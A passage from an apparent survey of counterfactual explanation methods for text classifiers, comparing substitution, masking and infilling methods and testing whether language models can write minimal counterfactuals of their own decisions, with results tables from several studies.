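The formula for perplexity helps explain why, as McAleese and Keane noticed, substitutions tend to raise it and rewriting tends to lower it.

Suppose a language model gives each token of a ten-token sentence a probability of 1/50, so that the perplexity is 50. A substitution method replaces one token with a word that has a probability of only 1/5,000. If the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity becomes

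$$50 \times 100^{1/10} \approx 79.$$

A second such substitution raises it to about 126. The increase may be larger in practice, because an unexpected word often makes the words after it less likely too.

A model that rewrites the sentence generates likely words at every position, so the more of the original it replaces, the more of the text consists of words to which a language model assigns high probability. If ten new tokens each have a probability of 1/20, for example, their perplexity is 20.

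*A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) describes turning biographies into vectors and reconstructing the text from them. Even when the vectors were not edited, the reconstructions had consistently lower perplexity than the human-written originals. The paper suggests that reconstruction simplifies the text. Low perplexity after a rewrite may therefore reflect blander wording and be a poor measure of the counterfactual's quality.

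*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives an example of how a rewrite can smooth a sentence. The prompt asks for minimal changes to "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." The answer is "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." This takes seven word edits on an eleven-word sentence, while replacing "dull", "predictable" and "failed" with "lively", "original" and "managed" would have taken three.

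The effect of substitution on perplexity also depends on which replacement words a method chooses. On SST-2, CLOSS changed more of each sentence than HotFlip on average, but its edited text had lower perplexity because a language model proposes its candidates. The link between more substitutions and higher perplexity must therefore hold mainly within each method.

### Central bank statements

Film reviews suit most of these methods because opposites such as "best" and "worst" are easy to find. Delaunay and colleagues warn that plausible counterfactuals need outside knowledge, such as a language model or a knowledge graph, which may not exist for a specialised field.

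In *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025) tested three methods in such a field. Their classifier, a large version of RoBERTa, labels sentences from the US Federal Reserve's speeches, minutes and press conferences as hawkish (favouring tighter monetary policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral.

The study compared Polyjuice, PPLM and RELITC. PPLM steers GPT-2 towards a target label as it generates text, and GYC builds closely on PPLM. RELITC is an infilling method. It masks the words most important to the classifier's prediction, then fills the gaps one at a time using a masked language model that receives the target label. The study did not include a method that only removes words.

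Each method produced five candidates for each of 494 sentences. Dobiczek and colleagues kept the candidate the classifier scored highest if it reached a randomly assigned target label, and otherwise picked one at random. Crowd workers then rated fluency from 1 to 5 for the outputs from 100 of the sentences. Central bank employees rated the outputs for five sentences on fluency and plausibility, meaning how well the text would pass for a real statement with the target stance.

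| | Polyjuice | PPLM | RELITC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target label reached | 34% | 51% | 74% |
| Edit distance | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Perplexity | 91 | 37 | 101 |
| Fluency, crowd workers | 3.40 | 2.86 | 3.43 |
| Fluency, experts | 3.45 | 2.26 | 3.90 |
| Plausibility, experts | 2.45 | 1.83 | 2.12 |

PPLM ranked first on perplexity by a wide margin, but people ranked it last. GPT-2 wrote PPLM's texts and a larger version of GPT-2 scored them, so Dobiczek and colleagues repeated the perplexity test with two other language models, one of them trained further on financial text. Both produced the same ranking as GPT-2, so PPLM's advantage does not come only from using GPT-2 to score its own text.

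Across individual texts, the crowd workers' ratings barely correlated with perplexity (−0.06) and correlated weakly with edit distance (−0.21). Texts with smaller edits tended to be rated more fluent. The correlation with edit distance was statistically significant but accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings.

PPLM may explain much of the link between larger edits and lower ratings. It made the largest edits, but it also writes to a fixed length, so it often stops mid-sentence, and raters were instructed to mark down unfinished sentences. The low ratings may therefore reflect missing endings rather than a general dislike of large changes.

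The experts' comments show how a small, fluent edit can still fail. One neutral sentence ended with "the expansion in economic activity is still robust". To make it dovish, RELITC replaced four of its 56 words, changing the ending to "the impact of the response is still robust". One expert's only complaints were that capital letters were missing and that the content was "not clear at all". Another called "impact of the response" too vague to carry a signal.

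Polyjuice got the highest plausibility ratings, perhaps because it adds fewer technical terms and so has fewer chances to misuse them. That ranking is tentative because it is based on only five sentences. None of the three methods reached a rating of 3, which the scale described as having several mistakes but reflecting the right sentiment.

Dobiczek and colleagues also tried GPT-4o on 25 sentences. They gave it a few examples of each label and asked for no more than five changes. GPT-4o reached the target label for 88% of the sentences and RELITC for 80%, but GPT-4o's edit distance was more than twice as large (0.29 against 0.13).

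GPT-4o ranked first on an automatic faithfulness score, although it had no information from the classifier when writing. Dobiczek and colleagues attribute this to how strongly the score depends on changing the label. They expect such a generator to introduce its own biases instead of explaining the classifier.

### What can distort a comparison

A method that succeeds only on easy texts can look sparser than one that also succeeds on hard texts. Suppose method A changes the label of 40 easy texts with one edit each and fails on the other 60. Method B also needs one edit for each easy text, and it changes the label of the 60 hard texts with four edits each. A averages 1 edit per success and B averages 2.8, although B does at least as well on every text.

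This could affect the distances that Delaunay and colleagues report, which cover only the counterfactuals that a method found. cfGAN changed DistilBERT's label for 3% of the text messages, so its distance there comes from about three messages. For Polyjuice, the researchers kept trying texts until they had 100 changed labels. Comparing methods only on texts where all of them succeeded would be fairer, but including cfGAN would leave few texts.

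Dobiczek and colleagues checked how much this matters by calculating their results with and without the failures. Leaving them out raised the edit distance from 0.31 to 0.36 for Polyjuice and from 0.69 to 0.76 for PPLM, but lowered it from 0.14 to 0.12 for RELITC. The three methods stayed in the same order, with larger gaps between them.

Methods also differ in how much they use the classifier being explained. CLOSS uses the classifier's gradients and tests hundreds of combinations on it, while FIZLE makes one attempt and is given only the original label. McAleese and Keane's results can't show how much of CLOSS's advantage comes from the gradients and how much from the number of attempts. Dobiczek and colleagues allowed each method five candidates, but this solves only part of the problem because RELITC still uses the classifier to choose which words to mask.

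Testing two methods under the same conditions can require changing one of them. To compare its own infilling method with MiCE, *CREST* (2023) replaced MiCE's RoBERTa classifier with a T5-based one and turned off the step that filters out invalid edits. Some of the tests also fixed the share of masked tokens instead of letting MiCE search for the smallest share. These changes make the comparison of the two generators fairer, but the results no longer describe MiCE as someone would use it to explain a decision.

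Blanks count as edits, but the size of the edit depends on whether a study counts words or characters. In the Polanski sentence, SEDC made three word edits and Growing Language made one. Counted by character, replacing "Polanski's", "best" and "films" with "MASK" takes 19 edits, while changing "best" to "worst" takes three. The ratio rises from three to one to more than six to one, largely because "Polanski's" is ten characters long.

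The type of average used for perplexity matters too. Polyjuice had the lowest perplexity of the five methods on McAleese and Keane's reviews, but one of the two worst in the study by Delaunay and colleagues. McAleese and Keane took the median to limit the effect of extreme values. In the central bank study, the standard deviation of Polyjuice's perplexity was almost twice its mean, so a few very odd sentences can dominate the mean. McAleese and Keane also used only Polyjuice's "negation" code for reviews, while Delaunay and colleagues used all eight codes, including those that delete or shuffle words.

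Flip rates depend heavily on which model assigns the labels. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues compared 15 models with 90 people as judges of whether edits had changed a text's true label. For news articles that Qwen2.5-32B had edited with FIZLE, the flip rate was about 78% with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, about 35% with RoBERTa, and 62% with people, who judged a sample of 45. Even the best model judges differed from people by about 23 percentage points on average.

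Models with no extra training on the task, from a different family than the generator, agreed with people most often. Models trained on the task agreed less often, although they were generally the most accurate classifiers of ordinary texts.

These results concern the true label, which matters for training data rather than for explanations. But they varied between judges, so a flip rate for one classifier may not hold for another. Flip rates on the text messages also differed by classifier. Growing Net changed 29% of the random forest's labels and 84% of DistilBERT's, while Growing Language changed 61% and 17%.

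The generators in these comparisons are also old. Polyjuice and PPLM use GPT-2, and GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o are several generations behind current models. Newer models sometimes edit less. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked for edits that would change the true label of IMDb reviews, the average edit distance was 0.559 for Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and 0.267 for Llama 3 (8 billion). But GPT-4o edited more than GPT-4 in their other tests, so we can't tell from the generators' age which way newer models would shift the results.

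More recent tests don't fill the gap. In the 2026 iFlip study, Wang and colleagues compared only prompting methods, with no method that removes words. They still measured fluency with GPT-2's perplexity.

### Do closer edits read worse?

McAleese and Keane's results on film reviews seem to show a trade-off between changing few words and producing readable text. The five methods rank in the same order on similarity to the original and on perplexity, from HotFlip, highest on both, to Polyjuice, lowest on both. The pattern is weaker on QNLI, where CLOSS stayed closest to the original but had lower perplexity than HotFlip.

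This evidence depends on perplexity, which falls when a language model rewrites a text, even if the text doesn't improve. The ratings of central bank sentences suggest the opposite. RELITC made the smallest edits, which keep most of a well-written sentence intact, and people rated its fluency as high as Polyjuice's or higher.

A real conflict can still arise when the only short edit is awkward. "Hilarious Asylum" changed the label with a single word, but making the headline sensible again would have required more changes. How often this happens depends on the candidate words. It should be rarer for film reviews, where "worst" fits almost anywhere that "best" does.

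There is even less evidence that a transparent search has to change more words. In the study by Delaunay and colleagues, Growing Net, which has one of the two most transparent searches, stayed closer to the original texts than the opaque methods did. SEDC is even more transparent, and its edits were longer than Growing Net's in both quoted examples, the headline and the Polanski sentence, but that is more likely because it can only remove words.

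The study can't show that opaque methods must make larger edits, because the ones it tested were not built to change few words. Delaunay and colleagues left out MiCE, which uses a neural network to look for small edits, because it takes too much computation, and they didn't test any prompted language model. In McAleese and Keane's results for film reviews, guided FIZLE came close to CLOSS in similarity (0.72 against 0.75), although its edits came from GPT-4-Turbo, whose workings nobody outside OpenAI can inspect.

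## Is a text with holes in it a fair test of the model?

Removing words can lead to longer edits than replacing them, and it produces texts that nobody would write. SEDC changed the label of the Polanski sentence by masking three words, which left "This is one of MASK MASK MASK". Perhaps those words were the evidence for the original label, or perhaps the classifier responds erratically to a row of blanks and hiding other words would have changed the label too.

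The range of texts a model learns from is called its training distribution. An input unlike any of them is out of distribution, and training gives the model little guidance on how to label it. This matters less for Martens and Provost's web-page classifiers, because nearly all of a page's word counts are already zero, so removing a word still leaves a fairly ordinary input. But a model like BERT processes words in context, so one gap can make the whole sentence unusual.

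*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) describes a sentiment classifier that was 97.9% confident that "It's also, clearly, great fun" was positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which normally fills unused space, lowered its confidence to 89.0%. The comma can hardly be evidence of a good film, so most of the drop probably comes from the padding token. The label stayed the same, but SEDC ranks words by such drops in the score, so drops caused by the padding token can steer its search towards the wrong words.

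### What a blank measures

The objection is usually that nobody can tell whether the prediction changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this version is too weak. For one particular trained model, they say, replacing the words clearly caused the prediction to change. Asking what would have happened if blanks had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

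Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words using a sentiment dictionary, then explains its decisions by masking. Masking turns every input into the same lone mask token, which never appeared in the dictionary, so all masked inputs get the same label. If that label is negative, masking changes the label of every positive word and of no negative word. Retraining the model from a different random start could reverse the pattern. The label changes are real, but they don't reflect what the model learned about "excellent" or "dreadful".

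A systematic lean of this kind is called missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by comparing how often a model predicts each class on incomplete inputs (q) and on complete ones (p):

$$\text{bias} = \sum_{c} q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

If a classifier labels half of all complete reviews negative but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 ≈ 0.19. A masking method could then flip positive reviews by masking only a few words but would have difficulty flipping negative ones, even if the model had learned equally strong evidence for both classes. However, a bias of zero doesn't show that blanks are harmless, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the class totals.

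### Deleting, blanking and replacing

Taking "best" out of the Polanski sentence has different side effects depending on the method.

| Intervention | Result | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| deletion | This is one of Polanski's films | "films" moves forward one place |
| mask token | This is one of Polanski's MASK films | an unfamiliar token appears |
| neutral word | This is one of Polanski's early films | the sentence makes a new claim |

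Deletion happens to leave a natural sentence here, but deleting "one" would not. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves a natural phrase with the opposite meaning, so even deletion can add evidence. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing bias in language models, uses masks because deletion disturbs the syntax and swapping one identity term for another introduces a new attribute. It replaces a multi-token term with one mask per token, so the remaining words keep their positions.

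A blank can also be so strange that it obscures any effect of the missing text. *OmniTrace* (2026) hid random passages from a model that handles text, images and sound. Replacing every token in a passage with the same average vector lowered the log-probability by 1.70 nats per token, which makes each token about 5.5 times less likely. The drop was the same whichever passage was hidden. With blank tokens instead, the drop was only 0.03 nats, or about 3% in probability.

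Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from film reviews and from the sentence pairs in SNLI. With each method, they removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they used the mask token or switched off the model's attention to the removed words. For RoBERTa on film reviews, deleting words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than switching off attention did. For BERT on the same task, setting word vectors to zero lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token did.

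Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model was often the worst option, with accuracy more than 10 points below the best. Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs are less familiar to the model, but accuracy could also fall because BERT, when it has to fill in most of a review, may write an ordinary review with a different opinion.

The result also depends on the model being explained. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters. They counted an edited review sentence as out of distribution if it was less predictable than 99% of the original sentences. For the version trained to follow instructions, 93–99% of texts with mask tokens were out of distribution, compared with 20–81% of texts with words erased and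 1–11% of texts with the gaps filled. For the version fine-tuned on the classification task, at most 2.3% of texts were out of distribution with any method.

Blanks may therefore be a bigger problem for a general-purpose language model than for a classifier built on one, which is a reason to be careful about masking parts of a prompt. Telling the model that some words are hidden may help. The test measures only how surprising the text is, not whether the surprise changed the label.

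### The case for fluent fillers

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues argue in *LIME-LLM* (2026) that classifiers should not have to judge "broken" text. Standard LIME turns "The movie was bad" into fragments such as "movie bad". LIME-LLM keeps LIME's linear model but has a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fill the gaps. Every unmasked word must stay unchanged.

For each text, it makes ten copies with neutral infills and ten with boundary infills. A neutral infill fits the context and is meant to keep the original label. A boundary infill is meant to push the classifier towards another label. The output is a score for each word, but each boundary infill that succeeds is also a counterfactual.

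Mihaila and colleagues call the typical failure of boundary infills the infilling trap. Language models tend to produce a fluent word rather than one that changes the label, so "terrible" may become "poor" instead of "great". The prompt therefore forbids synonyms of important words when the aim is to change the label.

Mihaila and colleagues used 50 texts from each of three datasets: film reviews (SST-2), toxic posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). They compared the word scores with human rationales, the words annotators marked as evidence for the label. The figures below give the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random ranking scores 0.5.

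| Method | How it tests words | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | deletes them | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | deletes them | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | uses the classifier's gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | paraphrases the text | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | fills the gaps | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM ranks first on all three, and its lead over LLiMe suggests that fluency isn't enough. A paraphrase changes many things at once, so it's hard to trace the effect of any one word. LLiMe also produced no valid explanation for 86% of the toxic posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked them.

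The gap between LIME-LLM and ordinary LIME is harder to interpret. If broken text only added noise, LIME's scores should move towards 0.5, but on CoLA LIME scored 0.255. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM. A systematic error, such as scoring the words for the wrong label, might explain part of the gap. SHAP, which also deletes words, did much better than LIME. On SST-2 it also beat LIME-LLM on a second measure that puts more weight on precision (0.455 against 0.425).

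The comparison also measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness to the classifier. This gives LIME-LLM an advantage because it tends to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words.

A neutral infill can also hide a word's importance. If "best" becomes "finest" and the label stays positive, the linear model gets an example in which removing "best" made no difference.

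### When the filler restores the evidence

The method that Kim and colleagues propose as a remedy for the comma problem, input marginalization, has this difficulty in a more general form. It doesn't choose one filler. BERT estimates how likely each word w is to appear in the gap, and the method averages the classifier's predictions over these words:

$$\bar f = \sum_{w} p(w \mid \text{rest of the text})\, f(\text{text with } w \text{ in the gap}).$$

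The original word's importance is the difference between the original prediction and this average. Kim and colleagues compare the two as log-odds. On film reviews, they found that this method identified important words better than replacing words with padding or "unknown word" tokens.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, point out that the original word is usually among the fillers. If BERT gives it probability q, and the other fillers lead to an average prediction g, then

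$$f(x) - \bar f = f(x) - \big[q f(x) + (1-q)\,g\big] = (1-q)\,\big(f(x) - g\big).$$

The difference can't exceed 1 − q, however much the classifier relies on the word. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the word's importance is at most 0.0003 for any classifier. Pham and colleagues confirmed this by randomising the weights in the classifier's last layer three times. The score for "hot" stayed near zero each time.

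Predictable words are common. BERT's first guess was the original word 49% of the time in film reviews, 59% in SNLI pairs and 65% in the longer passages of MultiRC, a reading test. When the guess was right, BERT gave it an average probability of more than 0.8.

Pham and colleagues also found a flaw in the test that had favoured input marginalization. It replaced the supposedly important words with BERT's suggestions and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell, so the method and the test used the same kind of edit. When they deleted the words instead, the ranking reversed. On film reviews, lower scores being better, the results were:

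| Way of scoring words | Test replaces words using BERT | Test deletes words |
|---|---|---|
| Input marginalization | 0.492 | 0.473 |
| Deleting one word | 0.507 | 0.424 |

For a less biased comparison, they removed each method's top-ranked words from the training and test reviews, then retrained the classifier. Accuracy should fall most when the removed words are the ones that best indicate the label. Removing 10% of the words lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% with the deletion scores, to 76.2% with input marginalization, and to 89.2% when the words were chosen at random. The two methods did not differ significantly when more words were removed or when BERT was used to replace the words. Plain deletion also agreed better with human annotators overall on all three datasets.

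### Redundant evidence

Pham and colleagues' classifier labelled the review "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" positive. When they deleted any one of the seven words, even "entertaining", the label stayed positive, with a confidence that rounds to 1.0. Judged one at a time, none of the words seems to matter. But the label must depend on something, and several words together probably provide more evidence than the classifier needs. This is the same problem as with "superb" and "masterpiece".

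A masking method deals with redundancy by removing pairs and larger groups of words, but this also makes the text stranger. Pham and colleagues measured how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers lost:

| Change to the text | Film reviews | SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| one token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| one token replaced using BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| about half the tokens deleted | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

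Removing a single word disrupts a text so little that a fluent replacement makes little difference. The large drops in the last row come from losing half of the evidence as well as from the strangeness of the text. But Pham and colleagues found that fluent fillers did help when many words were missing. They changed LIME to fill the gaps with BERT's top suggestions, then repeated the retraining test. Removing the top 30% of words lowered accuracy to 70.8% with this version and to 77.5% with ordinary LIME, but agreement with human annotators did not improve.

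The objection is therefore stronger when more of the text is missing. One blank in a 20-word review is probably harmless in most cases. SEDC's three blanks in the seven-word Polanski sentence hide 43% of it, which is close to the share LIME hides.

### Training the model to accept blanks

Another solution is to train the classifier on texts with blanks. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) leave half the texts in each training batch complete and hide a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, in the other half. The classifier has to predict the label from the tokens that remain.

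Madsen and colleagues tried this with RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy on complete texts, though training took up to about twice as long. When every token was masked, ordinary classifiers scored below a rule that always picks the most common label. The classifiers trained the new way matched that rule, which is the best one can expect with almost no information. The researchers also ran a statistical test comparing the model's internal vectors for masked test texts with those for held-out texts prepared in the same way as the training texts. They found few signs that the masked test texts were out of distribution.

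Madsen and colleagues found that scores based on masking words were the most faithful of those they tested on these classifiers. They masked words in order of supposed importance and measured how much faster accuracy fell than under random masking. On film reviews, masking one word at a time scored 51.6 and Integrated Gradients scored 31.8. But the test also masks words, so it may favour methods that do the same, as Pham and colleagues found with deletion. Madsen and colleagues didn't run the test on ordinary classifiers because they consider it invalid there, so the gain from the new training remains unmeasured.

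Hase and colleagues trained BERT in a similar way, which lowered its accuracy by 0.7 points on average. Their results suggest that decisive words are easier to find when incomplete texts are unfamiliar to the model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, their best search hid between 5% and 50% of the passage. This lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 73 points on average, compared with 48 points for the model trained on incomplete texts.

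Hase and colleagues' argument also limits this repair, because a model with different training is a different model. If a bank already uses an ordinary classifier, explaining a retrained copy doesn't explain the bank's past decisions. The repair works best when developers train the classifier this way from the start and deploy that version. Madsen and colleagues developed the method for masked language models such as RoBERTa and leave models that generate text to future work.

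Sridhar and colleagues offer a correction that takes less computation and leaves the model's weights alone. They multiply the output scores z by a matrix W and add a vector b, choosing both so that predictions on incomplete inputs match those on complete ones. With two labels, this requires fitting only six numbers. The correction still changes the classifier, as they acknowledge, and it needs the output scores, which some commercial models don't provide.

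Training on blanks makes them familiar to the model, but it also changes what a blank measures. At best, the model learns how likely each label is given the visible words. This equals the label's average probability over every word that could fill the blank, weighted by how likely each word is to appear there. Input marginalization tries to compute the same average, so a predictable word such as "hot" may look unimportant here too, because the model can partly infer it from the visible words.

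### Which intervention answers which question

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right way to remove a feature depends on the purpose of the explanation. They trained a model to predict deaths without giving it people's body mass index. When they filled in missing features with values consistent with the known ones, body mass index still received credit because it is correlated with features the model did use. This credit is useful for studying disease but misleading about the model. When they filled in missing features without regard to the known ones, body mass index received no credit. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) likewise recommends ignoring these correlations when the aim is to explain the model.

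Replacing words with likely fillers follows the correlations in the language. Deleting words or leaving blanks ignores those correlations and produces odd inputs, so the two approaches suit different questions.

| Question | Intervention | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does this model keep its label without these words? | delete or mask them | the strange text changes the label |
| Do these words add anything that the rest of the text doesn't imply? | average over likely fillers, or mask them in a model trained on blanks | a predictable word looks unimportant even if the model relies on it |
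| What could stand here instead and change the label? | replace them with words aimed at the other label | the new word supplies evidence unrelated to the original decision |

Masking counterfactuals answer the question in the first row, and two quick checks can reduce the risk. One is to mask an equal number of other words at random. If that often changes the label too, the blanks are probably responsible. The other is to delete the chosen words instead of masking them. If deleting them also changes the label, the mask token is less likely to be the cause, though the masked text and the shortened text may both still be unlike anything in the training data.

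## Can a language model write minimal counterfactuals of its own decisions?

A language model that labels a text can also edit it, so someone who wants a counterfactual can simply ask for one. This takes no mask token, no separate generator and no access to the model's gradients. Researchers test such self-explanations in three steps:

1. The model labels a text.
2. The model edits the text so that its own label should change.
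3. The model labels the edited text in a new conversation, with no record of the first two steps.

The edit is valid if the label in step 3 matches the target label from step 2. Several studies call the share of valid edits "faithfulness", but it is the same quantity as validity.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that the same weights produce both the label and the edit, so a model could in principle simulate its own response while editing. It may not need to, because a model that labels and edits texts much as people do will often succeed in changing its own label anyway. Replacing "best" with "worst", for example, changes the label for almost any reader. Success on film reviews is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge.

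### Edits, word lists and redactions

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy tested five chat models: two sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon, and Mistral 7B. The models classified film reviews (IMDb), answered multiple-choice questions about short passages (bAbI-1 and MCTest), and decided whether one text follows from another (RTE).

Besides edited texts, the researchers asked the model for two other kinds of self-explanation. In one, the model listed the words it needed to classify the text, and the researchers replaced them with "[REDACTED]". In the other, the model did the redacting. Either explanation counted as successful if the model, which was allowed to answer "unknown", could no longer classify the remaining text.

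| Self-explanation | Where it worked |
|---|---|
| edited text | Llama 2 and Mistral, consistently only on film reviews; Falcon did poorly throughout |
| list of important words | Mistral on film reviews; Llama 2 70B on RTE and bAbI-1 |
| redacted text | Falcon 40B on film reviews and MCTest; Llama 2 70B much as with its word lists |

No kind of self-explanation worked for every model and task. Rewording the prompts made little difference for Llama 2 70B, so the failures probably don't come from the wording of one particular prompt.

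The successes on film reviews could also involve very large edits. One reviewer called a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly awful, complained that it seemed to be set in America, and ended by calling it the worst film in a long time. Llama 2 70B was prompted to make the review positive with as few edits as possible, but it wrote a new, longer review praising a thrilling adventure. The rewrite still counted as faithful because the label changed.

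When the prompt asked for the opposite sentiment without naming it, the model kept the sentence structure but reversed nearly everything else. It changed "awful" to "fantastic", but it also made the Australian story American and the Irish accent Australian. Those two changes of nationality don't show which words the label depended on.

### Why the last step needs a new conversation

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran the third step both in a new conversation and with the first two steps still in the model's context. They tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, choosing the target label at random. For math problems, the target was the original answer plus a random number from 1 to 10. The table gives the share of edits that reached the target for two of the models when the prompt did not restrict the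 size of the edit.

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B, new conversation | Same conversation | Mistral Small 24B, new conversation | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 94% | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| Financial tweets | 88% | 71% | 82% | 100% |
| Decisions such as loans | 90% | 77% | 84% | 90% |
| Relation between two sentences | 87% | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| Income from census data | 67% | 99% | 53% | 99% |
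| Math problems | 13% | 61% | 0% | 86% |

The edited texts are the same in both conditions, so the differences come from the earlier conversation. Mistral's jump from 0% to 86% on math suggests that it mostly repeated the target number it had just seen. A user who checks a self-explanation by asking a follow-up question in the same chat could therefore be falsely reassured.

In one math problem, someone fills a box until it weighs 2 pounds, triples the weight, adds 2 pounds and doubles the result, which gives 16. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to change the problem so that the answer would be 25. The model changed the first weight to 3 pounds, which gives 22, and when it solved the changed problem in a new conversation, it answered 26. A first weight of 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

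This failure involves arithmetic as much as self-knowledge, because the researchers asked the model for a single exact number without showing its working.

Counterfactuals for film-review sentences had some of the highest validity, but also some of the largest edits. The average edit distance of the valid ones ranged from 42% to 80% of the text's length across the seven models.

### Checking edits against the true minimum

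None of these results show how small an edit could have been. Nobody can list every possible edit of a film review, so nobody knows which valid one is smallest. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided the problem by using tables small enough to check completely:

- **Income:** 80 ages and 24 levels of education, or 1,920 people. Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year?
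- **House prices:** 20 floor areas and various numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, or 1,600 houses. Does this house cost more than $1.5 million?
- **Heart disease:** 11 ages, two sexes, eight blood pressures and 11 cholesterol levels, or 1,936 patients. Does this patient have heart disease?

A template turns each row into a short description, and the model labels every row. The researchers can then look up the model's label for any edit and find the nearest row with the other label. The labels don't have to be right, since the researchers are only testing whether the model can predict its own labels.

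For distance, they used Gower's distance, which averages the change in each of the p features as a share of that feature's range:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\text{range}_k}.$$

Reducing a house from 10,000 to 9,500 square feet changes one of four features by 500 out of a possible 9,500, so the distance is 500/9,500 divided by four, or about 0.013. The excess distance of a valid edit is how much farther it is from the original than the nearest row with the other label is, so a perfect edit scores 0.

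Each of seven models received two prompts. One asked only for an edit that would change the label. The other asked for the smallest such edit and explained how to calculate the distance. These are averages over the models:

| Dataset | Any edit: validity | Excess distance | Smallest edit: validity | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% | 0.13 | 36.3% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 0.36 | 19.6% | 0.03 |
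| Heart disease | 97.9% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 0.02 |

When the size of the edit was not limited, the models changed the label with much larger edits than necessary. Asked to edit a house so that it would value it above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 set every feature to the maximum in the table 46% of the time. Such an edit is valid but shows almost nothing about where the model's decision boundary lies. When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, most edits were too small to change the label.

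If the model uses both labels, the table contains a smallest valid edit for every row, so this trade-off isn't inherent to the task. The models found that edit for 2.9% of rows with the first prompt and 14.9% with the second.

The 14.9% may even overstate the models' ability. With the second prompt, roughly half of the edits that changed the label were exactly minimal. But a model with no information about where the boundary was would also succeed on rows right next to it if it always made the smallest possible change. Mayne and colleagues attribute many of the successes to such rows.

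The two kinds of failure have different consequences. Suppose a model would stop rating a patient as high-risk only if the patient's blood pressure fell from 135 to 110 or lower, and a clinician asks what would have to change. If the model answers 80, the rating would indeed change at that pressure, but the goal looks much harder than it is. If it answers 130, which is close to the original, the rating would stay the same, and the clinician might choose a treatment based on a false answer.

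### Why the models miss

Mayne and colleagues checked whether the models' decision boundaries were stable. They reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B. Of the edits that had failed to change its label, 91.4% still failed with every wording, so inconsistent labels explain few of the failures.

Trouble with the distance formula explains only some of the failures. When the models had to pick the closest of four houses to a given one, the three reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time and the other four between 58% and 72%. o3 made no mistakes in 1,000 trials, but when asked for the smallest edit that would change its label, it gave one that changed the label for only 32% to 50% of rows, depending on the dataset.

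The remaining possible explanation is that the model fails to predict its own answers. The researchers read 30 reasoning traces from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and found no attempt to work out what the model itself would answer. The model reasoned instead about what makes houses expensive in general.

They then gave the model a six-step plan in which it had to propose an edit, predict the label it would give the edited version, adjust the edit, and repeat this for at least five candidates. In one trace, the house had 10,000 square feet and a label above $1.5 million. The model compared four small changes, correctly found that removing 500 square feet was the smallest, then predicted without further justification that this would bring the price below the threshold. Overall, the plan raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance also rose slightly.

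Asking a model for a minimal edit is therefore a poor substitute for searching for one, at least with these models. A user could instead ask for any edit that changes the label, then restore the original values or words one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the new label in place. This takes more runs of the model, but each step is checked against the label the model actually gives. The resulting edit may still be larger than the true minimum.

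### Does a larger model do better?

Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. When asked for the smallest edit on the income data, the small open model Gemma 2 27B matched o3 at about 50%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached 67%.

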